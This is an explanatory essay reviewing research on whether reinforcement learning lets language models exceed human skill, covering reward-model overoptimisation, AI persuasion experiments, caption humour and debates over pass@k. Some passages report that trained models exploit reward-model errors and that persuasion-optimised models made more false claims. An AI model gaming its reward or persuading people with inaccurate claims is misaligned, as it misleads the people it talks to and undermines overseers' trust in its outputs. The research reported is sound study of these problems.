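Later methods have not removed overoptimisation, including those that skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, also rises and then falls with these direct methods, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the curve well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes overoptimisation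 as a long-standing concern and aims to measure how much it limits the performance a model can reach. It also notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons.

Overoptimisation doesn't rule out superhuman performance, because quality might pass human level before it peaks. But a developer can't reach that level just by training for longer against a fixed reward model. In AlphaGo Zero, exploiting an error in the network's evaluations led to lost games, which corrected the error. Correcting a reward model in this way requires people to judge the policy's new outputs. Stiennon and colleagues' procedure allows for this, since they can collect comparisons of the latest policy's summaries and fit the reward model again.

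### Training models to persuade

Persuasion is a better test of Lee's claim than summaries of Reddit posts, because some people specialise in it and researchers can measure success by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Feedback is also cheap. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. It also warns that what people say straight after a conversation may not match what they later believe.

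*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

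The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Second, they built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the researchers used the reward model to choose one. They did not use it for reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 12 replies moves the output only about 1.6 nats from the starting model, so this was light optimisation by Gao and colleagues' measure.

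The first two rows below show the average effects of these methods on two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The third compares two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training by OpenAI:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
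| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

This is close to the comparison needed for Lee's argument. Imitating successful persuaders hardly helped, but using a reward model to select persuasive replies did. In the smaller Llama model, it raised the effect of a conversation from about 6 points to 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. That increase of about half is close to the 51% that Hackenburg and colleagues report as the largest gain from post-training.

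The researchers also estimate that ten times as much pretraining computation adds 1.59 points. Choosing replies with the reward model therefore raised the Llama models' scores by more than that would. However, the same method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model with less to choose from. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from a reward model.

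The reward model predicted changes of opinion and took no account of truth. More persuasive models made more factual claims per conversation, and more of those claims were false. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may instead arise because a model that keeps adding claims runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker ones, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research.

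### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether any model was better than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) made that comparison. Its human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The study also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

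The table shows how far each group shifted opinions in text conversations, compared with a control group, and how much further AI shifted them:

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
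| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

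The researchers did not train the models to persuade. They instructed general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to make their case with facts and evidence. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that a model needs direct optimisation for a skill to become superhuman at it. But the result doesn't come from imitation alone either, because the developers had already trained these models further after pretraining. The two versions of GPT-4o show that such training can make a large difference to persuasiveness.

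Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of people and versions of AI.

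These systems are superhuman at persuading strangers by text, if that means beating the specialists who took part. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and people might do better face to face. The AI also said much more than the debaters in the same time, and the constrained test suggests that it did not argue better word for word.

The AI also raised more money than experienced canvassers did. In another experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This lead of 14.7 pence comes from the later version of the study. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, quotes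 a lead of 10.8 pence from the June version.

Most of the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. Rewarding a model for the opinions people give straight after a conversation would therefore train it mostly to produce changes that don't last.

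The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A reward model trained on these impressions would get little training signal to penalise false claims.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with real campaign advertisements. On immigration, conversations with four models raised the share of people who supported a policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. These models had no special training in persuasion either. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most and could not respond to the viewer, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with people who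 can converse as much. Instructing the models to use information also worked less reliably than in the British experiments. It made little difference to most of the models and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

### Humour

Lee named humour among the skills that prediction alone leaves undertrained. The *New Yorker* runs a weekly contest that could serve as both training data and a test. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in thousands of suggestions, and other readers rate how funny they are. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) proposed training caption writers by reinforcement learning, using feedback from models that rank captions. At the time, models were worse than people at predicting the crowd's rankings and at explaining the jokes.

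Models have since become better judges. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time in earlier tests. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports that a small amount of training on human preferences can bring a model's rankings to expert level.

A judge that does well on typical pairs of captions might still be a poor guide to writing a winning one. The two captions in a pair often come from different parts of the ranking, so one is usually clearly better. To write better captions than the best human entrants, a model would need a reward model that can tell an excellent caption from a good one. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* includes a harder test, in which a model has to find one of the ten best captions among ten others that the crowd ranked from 1,000th to 1,009th. Even this tests only whether the model can recognise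 a top caption among much weaker ones. Optimisation would also push the writer towards captions unlike any that the judge has seen.

*On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) reports the newest results on writing captions, from a system that has a language model play several roles. Twelve people rated its captions for two sets of cartoons from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately funny". Its captions averaged 3.51 and 3.38, compared with 3.11 and 2.47 for the best of six other AI methods. These ratings compare AI methods with one another, so to test Lee's example, someone would have to train a caption writer on the contest's ratings and enter its captions, unlabelled, against those of the human finalists.

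## Does reinforcement learning create new skills or select existing ones?

Training on verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks each answer, has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new or only makes them more likely to give good answers that they could already give after pretraining.

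### How training on verifiable rewards works

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. Training repeats four steps for each question:

1. The model writes 16 answers, each with some reasoning and a final result.
2. A program checks the answers. Correct ones earn a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
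3. The program works out how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

The score in the third step, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push than a common one.

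The accuracy reward does not score the reasoning, so the model can reason in any way that leads to correct results. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The 77.9% and 86.7% scores are both above the average for human competitors, though DeepSeek did not compare the model with the best competitors. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

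DeepSeek presents these habits as strategies the model developed by itself, and argues that imitating human reasoning would have capped its performance. This is close to Lee's view. But the base model already solved 15.6% of the problems in a single attempt, so it had at least some of the skill before it received any reward.

### Measuring what a base model can already do

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

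$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.03% |

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem usually looks incapable after one attempt, but it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance is one in a million, it will almost certainly fail all 256.

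The same arithmetic applies to training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times, making about 26 attempts at each. If $p$ stays at 0.02, the chance that at least one of the 26 is correct is about 40%. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 40,000.

When all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such sets of answers "zero-advantage groups" and point out that the hardest problems are the most likely to produce them. The model may still improve on a hard problem indirectly, if what it learns from easier ones raises $p$ on the hard one. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens.

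A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, so training can raise a model's score for one attempt and lower its score for 256. On a benchmark with two problems, for example, the base model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

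### Evidence for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the largest base model solved around 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

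In another experiment, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Base models could solve almost all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled the base model's own more probable ones. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model.

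Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a later model than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. In this comparison, imitation extended what a model could do and reinforcement learning did not, which is the opposite of what Lee's argument would suggest. However, distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, and DeepSeek-R1 owed much of its strength to reinforcement learning.

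*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 school-level word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. In both cases, the model always chose the most likely token. Given 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Training had therefore made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve some of the time. The test covers only one small model on fairly easy problems, where a base model is most likely to succeed occasionally.

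Some apparent gains have even less to do with reasoning. In another small model that Du and colleagues studied, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5% during a short training run, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In a separate comparison, they added a few worked examples to a base model's prompt, which raised its accuracy on the word problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore recovered nearly all of the gain on the easy problems but only about a third on the harder ones.

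### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mainly selects existing skills, choosing better among the base model's answers should work about as well. In 2025, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed doing this with power sampling, which draws whole answers with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

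Sharpening a model's distribution over whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins with word A 60% of the time and then gives one of six equally likely answers, so that each has a probability of 10%. The other 40% of the time, it begins with word B and always gives the same answer. Raising the first word's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the model choose A 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers makes it choose B 98% of the time, because B leads to the single most probable answer.

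Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method on three pairs of base and trained models, and it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training on that benchmark. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement and increased the share of answers that never reached a final result from 12.2% to 22.4%. The method might do better with different settings or a higher length limit, but in this test a base model's most probable answers were often not its correct ones.

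Power sampling favours answers that were already likely under the model, so, like a majority vote, it strengthens an error that most of the answers share. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward can make a correct minority answer more likely, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and not on how probable it was.

### Whether pass@k gives credit for guessing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model can usually rule out many of the numbers, which improves its odds. Base models may also benefit more from guessing than trained models because their answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for its trained version.

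Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such school-level word problems, 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On AIME problems, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base models got more of their correct answers by luck than the trained models did.

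Code provides a stronger check, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on coding problems, so guessing probably doesn't explain why base models catch up.

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem that has a written solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually work, but argue that the limits they used, up to 1,024 attempts, are realistic. Any limit is still somewhat arbitrary. A base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail in 256 attempts and almost always succeed in 10,000. If reinforcement learning then made it solve the problem reliably, that could count as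 a new skill under the first limit and as selection of an existing one under the second.

Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill. A model that fails 256 times could still have around a 1% chance of success per attempt. A fall in pass@256 after training therefore shows that some successes have become rarer, but not that the model has lost the ability altogether.

A high pass@k also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A person who cannot check the answers gains little from 256 attempts if only one is correct.

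### Decisions the base model would not make

Zhang and colleagues examined where in an answer the improvement arises. They ran a base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

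| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. This third looks like selection, since one word was enough to bring out better work from the base model. The trained model's later choices contributed more, and simple rules could not imitate them. For example, the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is worthwhile.

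The base model may occasionally make these choices too. Zhang and colleagues say their result does not show that training created reasoning that was unavailable before. About three quarters of the replacements they examined in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody knows how many of them mattered.

Reinforcement learning can produce an answer that the base model would practically never give by making many ordinary choices more likely. If a solution depends on 20 choices, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it gets all 20 right about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, the model gets them all right 36% of the time. Training has only selected an already common option at each step, but the complete solution is new in practice. The model can't learn this from the 20-step problem alone, because it would practically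 never produce a correct solution to reward. It also needs shorter or easier problems that reward the same choices.

The mixture of the two models also weakens the idea that better choices must reduce variety. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. The mixture also takes more computation than either model alone, because both models run at every step.

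### Combining known skills

If shorter problems can prepare a model for longer ones, new skills should appear as combinations of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues make this claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which studied functions on strings of letters. For example, if $g$ reverses a string and $f$ puts it in capitals, then $f(g(\text{cab}))$ is BAC. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), the study showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine individual skills it already has.

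In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on algebra problems with three to five parts when the model had first imitated solutions with two linked parts. When it had imitated only single-part solutions, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could do every part separately. The paper describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

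Other experiments also suggest that practising skills separately is often not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and used reinforcement learning to train models on each skill separately. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills helped less with combinations.

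These results may differ because of how often each model succeeded at a combination before training. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions because correct attempts were so rare. A model that first imitated worked combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training in total. This fits the arithmetic of pass@k, although differences between the tasks and models could also explain the disagreement.

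Once a model can combine skills to some extent, reinforcement learning can extend those combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution such as $(3+5)\times(7-2)=40$ splits into two separate calculations, while $7-(2\times(5-3))=3$ is a chain in which each calculation depends on the next. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had seen in training and could use new arrangements of calculations. They learned the evenly split arrangements before the long chains, and remained unreliable on chains nested to the right, like the one above. Pass@k would not reveal these differences because it measures only whether an answer is correct.

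### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another objection to the evidence for selection is that many of the training runs were too short. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The run periodically reset the reference point used to measure how far training had moved the model. Performance rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

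These gains are large, but average scores don't show whether the starting model could already solve the same problems with more attempts. The model had also imitated DeepSeek-R1 before the run began, so its new abilities can't all be credited to reward.

Du and colleagues' longer run gives modest support to the same idea. Their short run had stopped improving because its learning rate had become too low. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model had learned most of the formatting early and improved its reasoning more slowly. They did not test whether the base model could have solved the additional problems.

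Cai and colleagues report clearer evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, though their method relies on a stronger model. They first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they took 20 problems from near this limit, had a teacher model write solutions, and trained the weaker model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

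The new methods of reasoning may have come from the teacher's solutions, with reinforcement learning making the model use them more reliably. Ordinary reinforcement learning had no teacher and used a different choice of problems, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of reward. But the model imitated only twenty solutions per round, far fewer than in ordinary distillation, so a few examples may make successes frequent enough for the model to keep improving through reward. Like copying a chess engine, though, this approach needs a teacher that can already solve the problems.

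### Why pretraining makes later selection possible

Reinforcement learning works only if good answers are not too rare at the start. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why next-token prediction tends to provide them. They define a model's coverage by

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data and $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives it. This is the share of answers in the data that the model underrates by a factor of $N$ or more, so a low value means good coverage. If a proof makes up 10% of the answers in the data and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the factor is 100. The proof counts as missing for $N=50$ but not for $N=1{,}000$.

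Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed, where $N$ is the number of attempts. They say reinforcement learning is also thought to need some form of coverage, but this is less well understood.

The logarithm in the prediction loss helps to produce good coverage because it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that people wrote. If a model underrates 5% of the answers in the data by a factor of 1,000 or more, its loss is at least 0.3 nats per answer higher than that of a perfect predictor. A training objective that counted only whether the model's first choice was correct would let it ignore uncommon answers without penalty.

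The perfect predictor in the earlier chess example blunders 30% of the time because it plays each move as often as the player it predicts. If the player finds a brilliant move 2% of the time in a given kind of position, the predictor does too. That makes it a mediocre player but a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs only occasional successes.

But a lower loss does not guarantee better coverage. Small errors on each token add up over a long answer, so the total loss grows with length and is a poor measure of whether the model can produce a good answer in a reasonable number of attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than the loss and does not depend on length in this way. In an experiment on paths through graphs, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while the model's predictions were still improving on average. The version of a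 model that predicts best may therefore not be the best one to train further.

The theory assumes that the pretraining data contains good answers with a reasonable probability, and Chen and colleagues see little hope for next-token prediction otherwise. This supports Lee's condition that a model must already be near human level before direct training can improve it further. The theory does not explain how a model could reach answers that nobody has written, unless the model can build them from parts that people have written.

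### How far selection could go

The two sides agree on several points. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and recommend longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over several turns. Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to extend a model's range. Both agree that training needs successful attempts to learn from, and that a stronger model's solutions can supply any that are missing. They have not settled how far a model can progress from easy problems to hard ones without such help.

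AlphaGo Zero improved greatly through repeated selection, although it started as a random network with a negligible chance of playing like a champion. Each round of training made better moves common enough for the next round to improve on them. Go made this easier because every game has a winner, so there are always winning moves to reinforce, however weak the players are. On a mathematics problem, a model can fail all 16 of its attempts, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce. Systems that set their own tasks, such as *Absolute Zero*, try to avoid this by choosing problems they can sometimes solve.

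Selection could also produce superhuman reliability without any new ideas. Suppose a task takes 100 steps. A base model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the whole task 13% of the time, while a specialist who gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 61% of the time. If training raises the model's accuracy to 99.9% per step, the model completes the task 90% of the time and beats the specialist, even though the specialist knows how to do every step.

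Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested still had room for much more of this kind of improvement. They trained one base model with six versions of reinforcement learning. On new problems of the same kind, each trained model's single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses, but much of it is probably problems that the model could solve but usually didn't. Closing the gap would not help with a problem that requires an idea the base model almost never produces. Training on such a problem would also need easier problems that lead up to the idea.

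## Why not train on the target skill from the start?

Skipping pretraining and rewarding the target skill from the start would probably fail for most skills, although DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. An untrained network almost never does anything worth rewarding, and it may have to learn simpler skills first.

### Learning the parts first

The quantization model was tested on a task in which a network classifies the sum of certain bits in a string as odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which positions each task uses. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds a composite task made up of simpler ones. Suppose task A uses the first three bits, task B uses the next three, and the string is 101100. The sum for A is 2, which is even, and the sum for B is 1, which is odd. The composite task uses all six bits, and their sum is 3, which is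 odd. A network that can already do A and B only has to combine their answers, since an even number plus an odd one is always odd.

In the main experiment, each string had 64 bits, plus those that specify the task. Each of the four simple tasks used four bits, so the composite task used 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on equal shares of all five tasks, so only a fifth of the examples were of the composite task. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. The researchers trained 40 more on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

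On this task, a network that uses only 15 of the 16 correct bits does no better than chance, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four small sums in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer did learn more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

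These networks received the correct answer to every example, so using a reward didn't cause the failure. Training on the target skill alone can fail even with perfect demonstrations.

However, Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks have effects this strong. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra data that helped in their experiment consisted of exactly the parts that the composite task required. The experiment therefore supports teaching a skill's prerequisites, which need not include unrelated subjects such as Roman history. But nobody has a full list of the prerequisites for, say, mathematical research, and varied text is an easy way to cover many of them without one.

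### How much information a reward carries

A reward for passing or failing also tells a model very little if the model nearly always fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information:

| Chance of success | Average information per attempt | Attempts needed for 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 |
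| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits | 47,000 |

A success at odds of one in a million provides about 20 bits of information, but the other 999,999 attempts provide almost none. The formula is symmetric between success and failure, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt on average. This makes it slow to train a competent model to be extremely reliable.

At the start of training, a model gets far more information from text than from reward. Suppose an untrained model considers all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely. Seeing the token that came next gives it 15.6 bits. If it instead guesses a token and learns only whether the guess was right, it gets 0.0003 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong and a wrong guess rules out only one token.

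In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that large models get about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining, since a partly trained model can already predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. He thinks an attempt at a long programming task might take a million tokens, which lowers the limit to 0.000001 bits per token.

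Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies a similar argument to whole training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, so its pass-or-fail rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. By Ord's estimate, 12.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text would carry up to 37.5 trillion bits, about seven million times as much.

### Why a little information can be enough

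Ord's figures are upper limits, and he warns that models may not learn all the information in the data. Rewards for partial success could also carry more than one bit. Most importantly, some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment helps with very little.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning supplies far less information than pretraining, but about the right objective instead of the wrong one. When a model imitates a successful solution, most of the update concerns wording that didn't affect the result, which can drown out the few choices that did. On this view, reinforcement learning works quickly when the model is only a few bits away from doing the task well,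 but learning a language from scratch takes far too many bits.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the necessary change can be. They froze all 7 billion or so weights of a Qwen2.5 model and trained only a handful of additional numbers, which adjust the existing weights in fixed directions. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

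| Numbers trained | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, too little to hold the rules of arithmetic or English, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the methods much as the essay does. Over many attempts, features that affect the reward stand out and the others average away, but a model imitating one written solution gets no signal about which of the solution's features matter.

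Some of the rise from 76% on GSM8K probably came from learning how to present an answer, because the same model scored 88.2% before any training when tested with a different set-up. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. The result on harder problems is more convincing. Training 196 numbers raised the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 53.2%, while training all its weights raised it to 55.2%.

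Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and can take them past human level, while pretraining supplies breadth. He expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as developers shift towards reinforcement learning. This would be compatible with Lee's proposal to train on one skill at a time, but it means each new skill would need its own training signal.

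### How much computing power goes to each stage

Until recently, developers used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, published in September 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, post-training took only a small part of training compute but was growing much faster than pretraining. Epoch AI expected that post-training could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year, because tripling it would soon mean nearly tripling total training compute.

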